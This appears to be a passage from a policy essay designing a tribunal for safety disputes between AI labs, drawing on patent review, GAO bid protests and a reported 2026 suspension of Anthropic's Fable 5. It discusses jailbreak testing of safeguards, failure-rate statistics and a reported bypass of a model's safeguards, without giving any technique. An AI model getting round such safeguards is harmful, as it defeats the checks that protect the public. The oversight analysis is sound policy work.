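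The gap can also help a patent owner that has already lost. Kroy, a patent company, sued Groupon over 13 of a patent's 115 claims. Groupon got 21 claims cancelled through inter partes review, and Kroy then sued over 14 others, some almost identical to the cancelled ones. The Federal Circuit let Kroy continue because Groupon had proved its case only to the lower standard, and a court should not take away property on that basis, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries February 19, 2025* (2025). In the kettle example, an owner that lost claim 1 could still sue over claim 2, and the court would decide for itself whether adding a whistle was obvious.

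When the Federal Circuit declined to rehear *Kroy IP Holdings, LLC v. Groupon, Inc.* (2025), its judges disagreed about whether a finding made under a lower standard of proof should carry over to a case with a higher one. Judge Timothy Dyk argued that Congress had meant patent review to replace litigation over validity, and that patent owners would now hold back near-copies of their claims. Chief Judge Kimberly Moore answered that ordinary legal principles do not let such a finding carry over, and that Groupon could file another petition.

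Moore's reasoning matters for AI because labs fear that a safety ruling would expose them to lawsuits. A tribunal might restrict a model because it has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Such a model is probably safe, so a court hearing a later claim for damages should not treat the order as proof of danger. The tribunal should state in every ruling which standard of proof it applied.

### Bills to raise the standard

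The PREVAIL Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in the House and Senate in 2025, would require clear and convincing evidence at the PTAB and presume every challenged claim valid. Senator Coons's office argues in its *PREVAIL Act Fact Sheet* that the present differences often lead to inconsistent results. Patent owners also complain about the cost. C4IP points out that lawyers must argue about the same earlier documents twice, under two different standards, without contradicting themselves.

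*Proposed Amendments to 35 U.S.C. § 316(e)* (2017) contains the same two changes as the current bill. The 2023 version of the PREVAIL Act passed a Senate committee by 11 votes to 10 and went no further. Generic drug makers oppose the current bill because they expect it to make drug patents harder to challenge. In November 2026 Coke Morgan Stewart, a former acting director of the patent office, was still urging Congress to set lasting rules for patent challenges (Stewart, 2026, *IP at a Crossroads*).

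A higher standard would change the result only in fairly close cases. Courts have not given "clear and convincing" a number, but if it means about 75%, the bill would save patents that the judges think are 50% to 75% likely to be invalid. The bill would also make the two forums agree more often, though Congress could do that just as well by lowering the standard in court.

Neither patent standard fits AI well, because a safety tribunal would usually have no earlier official decision to defer to or reconsider. It would do better to base its standard on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

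### A threshold based on the cost of mistakes

A tribunal can make two mistakes. It can restrict a safe model, at a cost of R, or clear an unsafe one, at a cost of C. If the probability that the model is unsafe is p, the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − p) × R, and the expected cost of clearing it is p × C. Restriction is the better choice when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × R, which is the same as:

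p > R / (R + C)

If clearing an unsafe model is as harmful as restricting a safe one, the threshold for restriction is a 50% probability that the model is unsafe, which matches the usual civil standard. If clearing an unsafe model is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It rises above 50% if restricting a safe model is more harmful. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or 91%, for a criminal conviction.

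Suppose that restricting a safe model would cost $100 million and clearing an unsafe one would cost $900 million. The tribunal thinks there is a 30% chance that the model in dispute is unsafe. Restricting it has an expected cost of $70 million (70% of $100 million), and clearing it has an expected cost of $270 million (30% of $900 million). If the challenger had to prove that the model was more likely than not to be unsafe, the tribunal would clear it, even though the expected cost of clearing it is almost four times as high.

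R should include customers' loss of a useful product as well as the respondent's lost sales. Some customers may have been using the model to find security flaws or develop medicines. C should include harm to people who never used the model, since neither lab would otherwise take it into account.

### What if nobody agrees on the costs?

One objection is that nobody knows C, and it could be enormous. If C is a million times R, the threshold is about one in a million. No lab could show that its model was that safe, so a challenger would win every case by describing a bad enough disaster.

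C is the extra harm the tribunal should expect if it clears an unsafe model instead of issuing the order, not the worst harm anyone can imagine. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, but leaving an unsafe model on sale would lead to such an attack only once in 1,000 cases. C is then $100 million. If a restriction would also cost $100 million, the threshold is back at 50%. C is smaller still if attackers can get the same help from another model.

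This answer does not work for every danger. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people is worse than almost any delay to a product, so the tribunal should accept a very low threshold for such a claim. But it should insist that the probability comes from evidence about the particular model, such as a repeatable test in which the model gave usable help. If general worries about AI were enough, the same argument would apply to every advanced model, including the challenger's. A legislature should decide whether to stop them all, not a tribunal hearing a dispute between two competitors.

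Judges can also disagree about the size of C relative to R and still reach the same decision. If one judge thinks C is three times R and another thinks it is nine times R, their thresholds for restricting a model are 25% and 10%. Both would restrict a model with a 30% chance of being unsafe and clear one with a 5% chance. They would disagree only about models whose chance of being unsafe is between 10% and 25%.

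The tribunal's founders should therefore set a rough ratio, before the first case, between the damage done by wrongly rejecting a challenge and the damage done by wrongly upholding one. Each category of harm needs its own ratio. If judges chose the ratios later, they could justify almost any result, and the two labs would spend much of the hearing arguing about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### What 8 failures in 200 attempts prove

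The formula requires a probability, which a test result does not directly provide. If Lab B's safeguard failed in exactly 2% of attempts, a test of 200 attempts would produce four failures on average, but about 5% of such tests would produce eight or more by chance. Lab A might wrongly argue from eight failures that there is only a 5% chance that Lab B kept its promise, and a 95% chance that it is in breach.

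Suppose a safeguard that meets the limit would have a 5% chance of producing a given test result. The tribunal would be wrong to conclude from that result that the safeguard has a 5% chance of meeting the limit. That probability also depends on how common bad safeguards are among those that labs challenge.

Suppose every challenged safeguard fails either 2% or 4% of the time. A test of 200 attempts gives exactly eight failures about 3% of the time with the better safeguard and 14% of the time with the worse one. If Lab B's safeguard fails eight times in such a test, the chance that it is the worse kind is 83% if half of all challenged safeguards are, but 35% if only one in ten is. With the same evidence, Lab A would meet the "more likely than not" standard on the first assumption and miss it on the second.

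More attempts make the assumption less important. If the neutral tester ran 1,000 new attempts and found 40 failures, the rate would still be 4%, but a safeguard that met the limit would fail at least that often in fewer than one in 20,000 such tests. Even if only one challenged safeguard in ten were of the worse kind, the chance that Lab B's was one of them would be above 99%. The estimate would also be more precise, as the 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, would narrow from about 1.7% to 7.7% for 8 failures in 200 to about 2.9% to 5.4% for 40 in 1,000.

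The closer a safeguard's failure rate is to the limit, the more attempts a tester needs to show that it is over. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 450 attempts for a four-in-five chance of catching a safeguard that fails 4% of the time, and more than 5,000 for one that fails 2.5% of the time. A tribunal could reasonably decide that detecting such a small excess is not worth the expense.

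These calculations assume that the prompts fairly represent the attempts covered by Lab B's promise, and that the attempts are independent. If Lab A's 200 prompts were 20 ideas, each worded in ten slightly different ways, one successful idea could account for all eight failures. Filing only the worst result from several tests would also distort the evidence. If Lab A ran the 200-prompt test ten times on a safeguard with a 2% failure rate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one run produced eight or more failures.

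Under Breyer's distinction between fact and law, the failure rate is a question of fact, so the standard of proof applies to it. Whether Lab B's 2% limit covers jailbreaks is a question of law, because it depends on what the lab's framework means, and the judges should decide it themselves. If Lab A proves a breach, the tribunal still has to assess how much harm the extra failures could do.

### Which lab should carry the burden?

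**The challenger must prove danger.** Patent law applies this rule to challenges to a patent's validity, and here it would protect labs from having to disprove every rumour. It works well when a rival can demonstrate the danger from outside, but when the proof is in the respondent's logs or internal tests, the respondent can win by withholding it.

**The respondent proves safety.** The lab that built the model knows most about it, and this rule would give it a strong reason to test thoroughly before release. But safety is very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a lab would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the safeguard's true failure rate were 1.8%, the lab would need nearly 30,000 attempts to have a good chance of proving that the rate was below 2%. Even then, somebody might invent a new jailbreak the next day.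 A competitor could also put any model at risk just by filing a challenge.

The burden of proof shifts to the respondent once the challenger presents a specific result that the neutral tester can repeat. The respondent must then answer with its own evidence. For example, Lab A would file its 200 attempts, and the tester would confirm the eight failures. Lab B would then have to hand over its internal test results and show, perhaps, that Lab A had used only the hardest prompts. If Lab B refused, the tribunal could assume that the results were bad.

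The shifting burden is the best of the three for most safety claims, because each lab has to prove what it is in a position to know. The rules must specify what shifts. The tribunal could require the respondent only to produce evidence, in which case the challenger loses if the judges remain undecided, or it could require the respondent to persuade the judges, in which case the respondent loses. Producing evidence is enough for an ordinary broken promise. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, the respondent should have to persuade the judges that its safeguards are adequate once the challenger's first showing is confirmed. To justify this heavier duty, the first showing should have to meet a higher standard than the one for opening a full hearing.

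A respondent may also repair its model during the case. Once the challenger has proved a weakness, the respondent should have to prove that the repair works. Patent law differs. Under the Federal Circuit's *Aqua Prods. v. Matal* (2017), the petitioner has to prove that new claims are unpatentable too when a patent owner proposes new wording. That is a poor rule for a repaired model because, while anyone can read an amended patent claim, only the respondent knows what it changed in the model and what else the change affected.

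### Harsher orders need stronger proof

R depends on what the tribunal orders. Making a lab repair a filter costs much less than making it withdraw a model, so the tribunal can order a repair on weaker evidence. But a milder order may also prevent less harm. The table gives hypothetical figures for one model and three possible orders.

| Order | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is unsafe | Chance of danger needed to prefer this order to the next milder option |
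|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the filter | $5 million | $45 million | 10% |
| Sell only to vetted customers | $50 million | $150 million | 30% |
| Withdraw the model | $300 million | $200 million | 83% |

For the last column, the tribunal applies the formula to the difference between one order and the next. Withdrawing the model costs $250 million more than limiting it to vetted customers but prevents only $50 million more harm, so the threshold is 250/(250 + 50), or 83%. If the tribunal compared withdrawal only with doing nothing, the threshold would be 60%, and it would sometimes withdraw a model when limiting it to vetted customers would have been better.

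The thresholds in this example correspond roughly to familiar legal standards. The tribunal could order a repair on a well-founded suspicion, but would need clear and convincing evidence to order withdrawal. If criminals could easily pose as vetted customers, and withdrawal would prevent another $2.5 billion of expected harm, the threshold for withdrawal would fall from 83% to 9%. A rule that always required the strongest proof for the harshest order would therefore fail in the cases where that order mattered most. The founders should base the standard of proof on both the order and the category of harm.

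Sotomayor's practical objection to a varying standard, that nobody may know whether a patent examiner considered a particular document, has less force in a safety challenge. The challenger can state in its filing which harm it alleges and which order it wants, so both labs would know from the start what they had to prove. If the evidence were too weak for that order, the tribunal could still grant a milder one.

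## Which challenges should get a full hearing?

A full hearing of Lab A's complaint would need a neutral tester, several experts and weeks of work from both labs, so a tribunal needs a simpler way to decide which challenges deserve one. The US patent office has three tests of whether a challenge is strong enough. It also rejects strong challenges for other reasons, which became the larger obstacle for challengers in 2025.

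### Three tests of strength

| Procedure | What the challenger must show at the start |
|---|---|
| Ex parte reexamination | There is a "substantial new question of patentability" |
| Inter partes review | The challenger has a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim |
| Post-grant review | At least one claim is more likely than not unpatentable |

To pass the first test, a challenger need only raise something important that the office has not already considered. The same test applied to inter partes reexamination, the forerunner of inter partes review, and the office granted 95% of requests, according to the House committee that reported on the America Invents Act in 2011. Congress replaced that test with "reasonable likelihood", which Senator Jon Kyl, one of the Act's sponsors, compared to the showing a court requires before granting a preliminary injunction.

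Congress set a slightly higher bar for post-grant review, where petitioners can raise almost any ground of invalidity. Some of those grounds depend on witnesses and internal records, and Kyl said the office wanted petitioners to bring a complete case from the start. That reasoning would work badly for AI challenges because the respondent holds many of the records.

In post-grant review, the patent office may also open a trial on an unsettled legal question that matters to other patents. This second ground suits AI better than the first. An AI tribunal could likewise take a case to settle the meaning of a phrase that several labs use in their safety frameworks.

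### How the office came to refuse strong petitions

The patent office built a second screen on the Director's freedom to refuse even a strong petition. Its best-known part comes from *Apple v. Fintiv*, a 2020 decision about patents that are also in dispute in court. The PTAB listed six factors for deciding whether to leave such a dispute to the court:

1. Whether the court has paused its own case, or would do so if the PTAB opened a trial.
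2. How close the court's trial date is to the PTAB's deadline for a decision.
3. How much work the court and the parties have already done.
4. How far the arguments in the two places overlap.
5. Whether the petitioner is also the defendant in court.
6. Anything else that matters, including the strength of the petition.

Under these factors, a kettle maker whose court trial was four months away could be denied a review, however good its old catalogue was as evidence. For several years, petitioners could avoid this by promising not to use in court any argument that they raised, or could have raised, in the review. This promise, called a Sotera stipulation after the case that established it, was usually enough, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026).

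Coke Morgan Stewart ended that exception as acting director in 2025. She withdrew the earlier guidance in February, and in March the office told judges that a strong petition alone would not decide the *Fintiv* question (Winston & Strawn's *Patent Office Issues New Guidance for PTAB Proceedings*, 2025). Two days later, Stewart divided screening into two stages. The Director would first consult at least three judges and decide whether to refuse a petition on discretionary grounds. A panel would then assess the strength of the remaining petitions (Morrison Foerster's *Pivot At The PTAB*). In her memo, she called the arrangement temporary and cited the judges' workload (Haug Partners' *The PTAB's Overhaul of Its Discretionary Denial Procedures Signals a Pro-Patent Pivot*).

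Stewart also introduced a new reason for refusal, "settled expectations". The longer a patent has been in force, the more its owner can expect that nobody will challenge it in a review. The doctrine mainly affects petitions against patents more than about six years old. A group of 22 law professors and the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2025) calculated that it protects two thirds of issued patents and nearly three quarters of those that owners are enforcing. A petitioner can sometimes overcome it by showing that the examiner made a serious mistake when granting the patent.

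Many companies had already paid for and filed petitions when these rules appeared, and they lost those petitions under the new rules. An AI tribunal could avoid this by applying any new screening rule only to later challenges.

### The Director takes over, then hands back half

On 17 October 2025 Squires, by then the Director, also took over deciding whether a challenge was strong enough for a trial. In an open letter, USPTO (2025) gave three reasons. Judges who both open trials and conduct them may appear to be creating work for themselves. Panels had at one point opened trials in more than 95% of the cases referred to them, perhaps because they took a referral as a hint to open a trial. And the statute gives the decision to the Director, not to the judges.

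Squires usually announced results in summary notices that covered many cases and gave no reasons, although he could write a decision when a case raised something new. Public Citizen and the law professors complained in a letter dated 2 December that he had denied all 91 petitions since the takeover without explanation. Their count was already out of date because he had granted the first trials on 1 December, also without a written opinion (WilmerHale, *PTAB/USPTO Update*, 2025).

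Even petitioners who passed the discretionary screen could not be sure of avoiding a later refusal on discretionary grounds. By late May 2026, Squires had let 24 petitions through the screen and then refused them on such grounds, according to Kass (2026), in *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*.

He set out his principles that month in *Magnolia v. Kurin*, a decision that binds the office in later cases. Under it, the Director weighs the economy, the integrity of the patent system, and the office's efficiency and ability to meet its deadlines (USPTO, 2026). In practice, the relevant facts include whether a party manufactures in America and whether it is a small business, according to Morrison Foerster's *Director Squires Reinforces PTAB's "Alternative to Litigation" Approach with IPR Denial*. Neither fact affects whether the patent is valid.

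Since 16 November 2026, panels of judges have again decided whether petitions are strong enough, and a different panel conducts the trial. Squires still applies the discretionary screen. In *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, Squires and Duffy (2026) write that the suspicion of self-interest among judges "has no basis in fact or reality". They also report that Squires refused 15% of petitions on discretionary grounds in September 2026, compared with about 60% in June 2025, and they attribute the drop to petitioners learning what the office wants. That learning and the collapse in filings probably both contributed.

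### The rule proposed in October 2025

On the day of the takeover, the office also proposed to turn much of its discretion into fixed rules. Under Federal Register's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), it would refuse to open an inter partes review in any of these situations:

- The petitioner will not promise to stop arguing, in every other forum, that the patent is obvious or not new.
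- A court, the International Trade Commission or the patent office itself has already upheld the claim, even if a different company brought that case.
- A court or the Commission will probably rule on the same kind of argument before the PTAB does.

The promise goes further than a Sotera stipulation because the kettle maker would have to give up the argument that the inventor had been selling the kettle for years before applying, even though the PTAB has no power to hear it. The only exception is for "extraordinary circumstances", such as an earlier challenge brought in bad faith or a substantial change in the law by Congress or the Supreme Court. A newly discovered document, however damaging, would not count.

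The proposal drew more than 11,000 comments. The office sent a final version, still unpublished, to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 22 July 2026 (Fish & Richardson, *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*). Such reviews can take from a few days to about three months. The reviewers held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents (Law360, *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*). The latest reports are from mid-October, when the Innovation Alliance, a group that supports the rule, was still urging the administration to finish it (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

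### Harassment, or a way around Congress?

The office mainly objects to duplication. By its count, 54% of petitions are among several against the same patent, and most petitioners are also attacking the patent in court. If the court pauses its case to wait for the review and the owner then wins, the owner has lost at least 18 months. Reviews also take up judges' time, which delays appeals by inventors whose applications the office rejected and who have nowhere else to appeal. C4IP repeats a 2008 warning from several senators that a large manufacturer might drag small patent owners into such proceedings and wait "until they run out of money".

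To support its case, the office calculates that if 70% of experienced practitioners think a patent claim is valid, the claim has a 70% chance of surviving one fresh review but only a 49% chance of surviving two. This assumes the panels judge independently. If both would judge the same evidence in the same way, a claim that survived once would nearly always survive again. For AI safety, the same arithmetic partly supports more reviews. If two independent challenges each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden danger, there is a 51% chance that at least one will expose it.

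Patent owners broadly welcomed the proposal. Netlist, a memory company that has faced many petitions, wanted an end to "multiple bites at the apple", and Nokia and InterDigital, which license patents, also supported the changes, according to RPX's *Stakeholders Spar over USPTO Proposal to Limit AIA Reviews* (2025).

The opponents argue first that the rule is illegal. Congress wrote its own limits on duplicate challenges, which bind only the petitioner and those closely tied to it. Apple and Honda say the office cannot replace these with broader limits, and Canon adds that the office may regulate its own proceedings but not which defences a company can raise in court. Former Senator Patrick Leahy, whose name the Act bears, and 13 other former lawmakers made a similar case. Canon's point looks strong, because the promise would remove arguments from courts, which the office does not run. The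 law professors are less convincing when they say the Director broke the law by refusing a petition that was strong on some claims and weak on others, because the statute's "reasonable likelihood" is only a minimum for opening a trial.

Opponents also expect worse patents to survive. Amazon points out that the first company to be sued often fails to find the best old documents, so an early failed challenge should not bind everyone else. Apple predicts that owners would sue small, poorly advised companies first, then use those wins to block larger companies' requests for review. Owners could also choose a court with early trial dates. Two federal districts in Texas known for such dates received 47% of patent lawsuits in the second quarter of 2025. Patients For Affordable Drugs, a campaign group, argues that many of the drug patents the PTAB has cancelled would have been safe under "settled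 expectations", because they were more than six years old.

Some supporters had doubts too. C4IP feared that the rule as written could discourage companies from using the procedure altogether, according to IPWatchdog's *Current and Former Lawmakers Lock Horns in Comments*.

The office's position is most persuasive when one company makes the same argument in two places, and least persuasive when the rule would bind a company that took no part in the earlier case. An AI tribunal would rarely hear an argument that was also before a court, because a court is unlikely to be deciding whether a rival's model meets its safety framework.

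### What a screen catches and what it loses

Any screen will make mistakes. Suppose labs bring 100 challenges, of which 20 are sound, meaning that a full hearing would uphold them. The tribunal can't identify those 20 from the filings alone. Its screen passes 90% of the sound challenges and 25% of the unsound ones.

The tribunal hears 18 of the 20 sound challenges and 20 of the 80 unsound ones. It holds 38 hearings instead of 100, and 47% of them concern sound challenges instead of 20%.

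The tribunal then tightens the screen so that it passes only 70% of the sound challenges and 10% of the unsound ones. It now holds 22 hearings, 14 of them on sound challenges. The share of hearings on sound challenges rises to 64%, but the screen rejects six sound challenges instead of two.

The table adds a third possibility, based loosely on the patent office in June 2025. In this case, the tribunal refuses 60% of challenges for reasons unrelated to their strength, then applies the original screen to the rest.

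| Screen | Sound challenges heard | Unsound challenges heard | Total hearings | Sound challenges lost | Share of hearings that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| Original | 18 | 20 | 38 | 2 | 47% |
| Tighter | 14 | 8 | 22 | 6 | 64% |
| 60% refused regardless of strength, then original | 7.2 | 8 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 47% |

The last screen loses nearly two thirds of the sound challenges. The share of hearings that involve sound challenges is the same as under the original screen, so nobody could detect the loss from the tribunal's success rate at trial. The patent office's discretionary refusals are somewhat related to strength, since an examiner's mistake can count in a petitioner's favour, but the example shows why such refusals can shut out many sound challenges. A tribunal that simply has too many cases would lose far fewer good ones by tightening its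 screen for strength.

Whether to tighten the screen depends on what a hearing costs and how much harm a sound challenge would prevent. If each hearing costs $10 million, including both labs' expenses, the tighter screen saves $160 million by avoiding 16 hearings, but it also rejects four more sound challenges. Tightening is worthwhile only if the average sound challenge would prevent less than $40 million of harm. That threshold would be somewhat higher if hearings sometimes upheld unsound challenges, because hearing fewer of them would also reduce the risk of restricting a safe model.

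A challenger turned away by the patent office can usually still go to court, though the case will often be slower and more expensive. A lab turned away by an AI tribunal would probably have nowhere else to bring its challenge, and the model would stay on sale. The tribunal would also have far fewer cases than the patent office. If five labs each brought two challenges a year, the original screen would let through about four of the ten. The tribunal should therefore start with a fairly loose screen and tighten it only if weak challenges become a burden.

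### Should the tribunal refuse strong challenges at all?

Most of the patent office's reasons for refusing strong petitions do not carry over to AI. *Fintiv* makes sense because a court is about to decide the same question. "Settled expectations" protects people who invested in a patent over many years, whereas a model may be obsolete within a year. The tribunal should treat a long record of safe use as some evidence that a model is safe, but the record shouldn't prevent a hearing, because researchers may find a new way around a safeguard long after release.

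Two grounds for refusal seem worth keeping, apart from any rules about repeat challenges. The tribunal could decline a case if no order would make a difference, such as when the respondent has permanently withdrawn the model and nobody else has a copy. It could also decline if a regulator with the power to order the same remedy will decide the same question sooner. The founders should write these grounds down and not let the tribunal add to them during a case. A general power to consider the economy or the public interest would encourage labs to argue about jobs, national champions and competition with China before anyone had looked at the model.

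The tribunal should also judge the strength of a challenge before deciding whether to refuse it on discretionary grounds, the reverse of the patent office's order. Considering discretionary refusals first saves more work, but then nobody learns how many of the refused challenges were strong. If the tribunal had to state in writing that a challenge was strong before declining to hear it, it would probably decline fewer strong challenges, and outsiders could count the ones it did decline.

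### Who should screen, and should they give reasons?

Squires's worry about judges who choose their own cases deserves some weight, though he later dismissed it. Judges who have found a challenge promising may be reluctant to conclude later that it is weak, and judges paid per hearing would have a reason to open more hearings. The patent office's newest arrangement largely solves the first problem, because one panel opens the trial and another conducts it. An AI tribunal could do the same if it had enough qualified judges, and could solve the second problem by paying them a salary.

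Letting one senior official decide which challenges get a full hearing makes the results more consistent and gives the public someone to hold responsible. But the policy can then change whenever a new official takes over, as it did in 2025. One official is also easier for the leading labs to lobby, given their wealth. A small panel with fixed written criteria is safer.

The panel should give reasons for every refusal. The patent office could cite a lack of time because it decided hundreds of petitions a year, but an AI tribunal with ten challenges a year could not. One or two pages would be enough to tell the challenger whether its test was flawed, its evidence was weak or its allegation was outside the tribunal's powers. Quinn Emanuel says even Stewart's short decisions showed petitioners what to change. If the reasons would reveal how to defeat a safeguard, the tribunal could give the full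 version only to the two labs' outside lawyers and publish a version without those details.

The tribunal should give only brief reasons for admitting a challenge. If it publicly stated that a model was "reasonably likely" to be dangerous, the respondent could lose customers months before it had a chance to answer. The tribunal could say only which allegations it will hear and that it has not yet decided whether they are true.

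### Admitting part of a challenge

Since the *SAS* ruling, the PTAB has had to review a whole petition or none of it. If the Director refuses a petition because some of its arguments are weak, as the law professors say Squires did, the strong arguments go unheard too. This gives challengers a reason to leave out any argument they are unsure of.

The tribunal should screen each allegation separately. For example, a lab might allege that a rival's model helps users create malware, helps them create pathogens, and behaves deceptively, but have repeatable results only for malware. The tribunal would hear the malware allegation, refuse the other two with reasons, and let the lab file them again if it found new evidence.

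Admitting only some of a challenge's allegations can understate the risk when the allegations depend on each other. A weak filter might matter little by itself but a great deal in a model with a dangerous capability. If the challenger can explain such a link, the tribunal should keep the allegations together.

### Should a severe danger get an easier hearing?

A hearing is worth holding if its chance of leading to a useful order, multiplied by the harm the order would prevent, exceeds the cost of the hearing. If a hearing costs $10 million, a challenge that could prevent $50 million of harm needs more than a 20% chance of success to deserve one, while a challenge that could prevent $1 billion needs more than 1%. Requiring the same chance of success for all challenges would therefore set the threshold too low for minor harms or too high for catastrophic ones.

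The danger is that every lab would allege a catastrophe. The tribunal can guard against this by keeping the required quality of evidence the same when it lowers the required chance of success. Even for the gravest allegation, the challenger should have to file a specific test on a named version of the model. Before the tribunal decides whether to open a hearing, the neutral tester could repeat a small sample of the prompts, and an expert could check whether the answers would help an attacker. These checks would cost little compared with a hearing and would dispose of challenges that rest only on an alarming story.

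The threshold should also be based on the challenger's chance of winning rather than the chance that the model is unsafe, because the two can differ widely. In the earlier example of three possible orders, a 10% chance of danger was enough to justify an order to repair a filter. A screen that required a 50% chance of danger would turn away a challenger that was certain to win that order.

For most allegations, "a reasonable likelihood of winning at least one order" is a sensible starting threshold. For the few harms that the founders list as catastrophic, something closer to the old "substantial new question" threshold would be better, provided that the tester can reproduce the result. The 95% pass rate that troubled Congress would matter much less to a tribunal with a handful of such cases a year. Making a hearing easier to get would not make the case easier to win, because the burden of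 proof would stay the same.

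## How fast must a decision come, and what happens to the model meanwhile?

Claude Opus 4 went on sale on 22 May 2025. If a rival had challenged it that day under the inter partes review timetable, the ruling would have been due in late November 2026. By then Anthropic had released seven newer Opus models and had stopped offering Opus 4 in June, according to its *Model deprecations*.

### How many versions appear in 18 months?

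Model releases sped up in 2026. endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays in support, lists 15 Claude models released on 12 dates between 5 February and 9 November. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT-5.5*, 2026) and followed it with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June. 9to5Mac covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026) and, according to its *Release notes* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

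| Models | Release dates | Average gap | Further releases in 18 months at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude models | 12, from 5 February to 9 November | 25 days | 21 |
| Claude Opus only | 5, from 5 February to 22 September | 57 days | 9 |
| The five OpenAI releases above | 5, from 23 April to 26 October | 47 days | 11 |

Some of these releases are smaller, cheaper models that don't replace an earlier model, so the Opus row is the best guide to how soon a disputed model would have a successor.

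### Why the patent clock holds

Patent judges usually meet their deadline because the statute sets it, discovery is limited, and the petitioner files its main evidence at the start. An AI tribunal could copy all of this except the tight limit on discovery.

The patent timetable also sets no rule for the period before the ruling. The owner can keep enforcing a claim until it has lost its last appeal, which at recent speeds comes more than three years after the petition. If the owner has also sued, the judge in that lawsuit decides whether to pause it. So a kettle maker may have to pay for a licence long before the patent office cancels the claim. An AI tribunal would have no court to decide what happens during the wait, so it needs its own rule.

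### A faster model: contract-award protests

The US government settles another kind of dispute between competitors in a little over three months. A company that loses a government contract to a rival can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The protest is formally against the agency that awarded the contract, but the rival could lose the contract as a result.

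GAO has to decide a bid protest within 100 days. It requires no formal briefs, and some companies manage without a lawyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*. In fiscal 2026, a government shutdown closed GAO for 43 days with 249 protests open, and GAO extended the deadlines by one day for each day it was closed. With those extensions, it met the deadline in every case that year.

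A prompt protest also halts work on the contract until GAO rules. The agency must stop the work if GAO notifies it of the protest within 10 days of the award, or within five days of the meeting at which the agency explains its decision to the loser. Congress wanted to stop agencies from letting the winner carry on and then arguing that it was too late to change, according to Arnold & Porter's *Establishing Trends in Override Case Law* (2007).

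Without a pause, a successful challenge can still come too late to change the outcome. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* describes an agency that refused to follow GAO's recommendation because the contract winner was already doing the work and switching would cause "unacceptable delays". The pause is more important because GAO can only recommend a remedy.

An agency can override the pause if circumstances are too urgent to wait or if continuing is in the country's best interests. In March 2026, an agency that trains federal law enforcement officers overrode the pause two days after a protest over temporary training facilities, and the protester went to court to restore it, according to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*. Another agency relied on both grounds when it overrode a pause in December 2023, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. Judges check these reasons, and in *Supreme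 Foodservice GmbH v. The United States* (2013), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found no immediate threat to health, safety or welfare to support a military supply agency's claim of urgency.

Protesters seldom win a ruling, but they often get some relief. In fiscal 2025, GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, or 14%, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). But 52% of protests led to some relief. That figure includes cases in which the agency corrected its decision voluntarily, as Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains. Agencies seem to have done this roughly 15 times for every protest GAO upheld. Pausing the contract probably contributes, since an agency that wants the work to start has a reason to fix an obvious mistake quickly.

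The pause also gives losing bidders a reason to protest without a good case, especially a company that holds the old contract and may keep the work during it. Congress responded with a "loser pays" provision in the 2026 defence act. Three lawyers at Covington & Burling argue in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that there is no wave of frivolous protests. Lawyers who handle protests have an interest in saying so, but cases did fall by 6% in fiscal 2025.

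GAO has an easier job than an AI tribunal would, because it mostly reviews an agency's records of a decision already made. An AI tribunal would have to run new tests.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a warning from Amazon led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, with no tribunal involved. Amazon builds its own models but has also invested billions in Anthropic. It alerted the US government after its researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June.

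Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak of Fable 5 (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

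The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using either model, an order that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a single filter against the technique and a government testing centre had reviewed the safeguards (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*).

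A lab can therefore repair a safeguard, and a neutral body can check it, in less than three weeks. A tribunal could have been nearly as quick and much fairer, because it would have shown Anthropic the evidence before ordering anything and could have asked whether the company could block only some users. Customers would have gained too, since Anthropic normally gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

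### Three rules for the waiting period

**The model could stay available** until the tribunal rules, just as a patent stays in force during patent review. A challenger would then gain nothing from a slow case, but the respondent would gain a lot, because after a two-month delay it may have replaced the model anyway. This rule is acceptable when the complaint is about a minor broken promise. It doesn't work when the danger is grave, least of all when a lab is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

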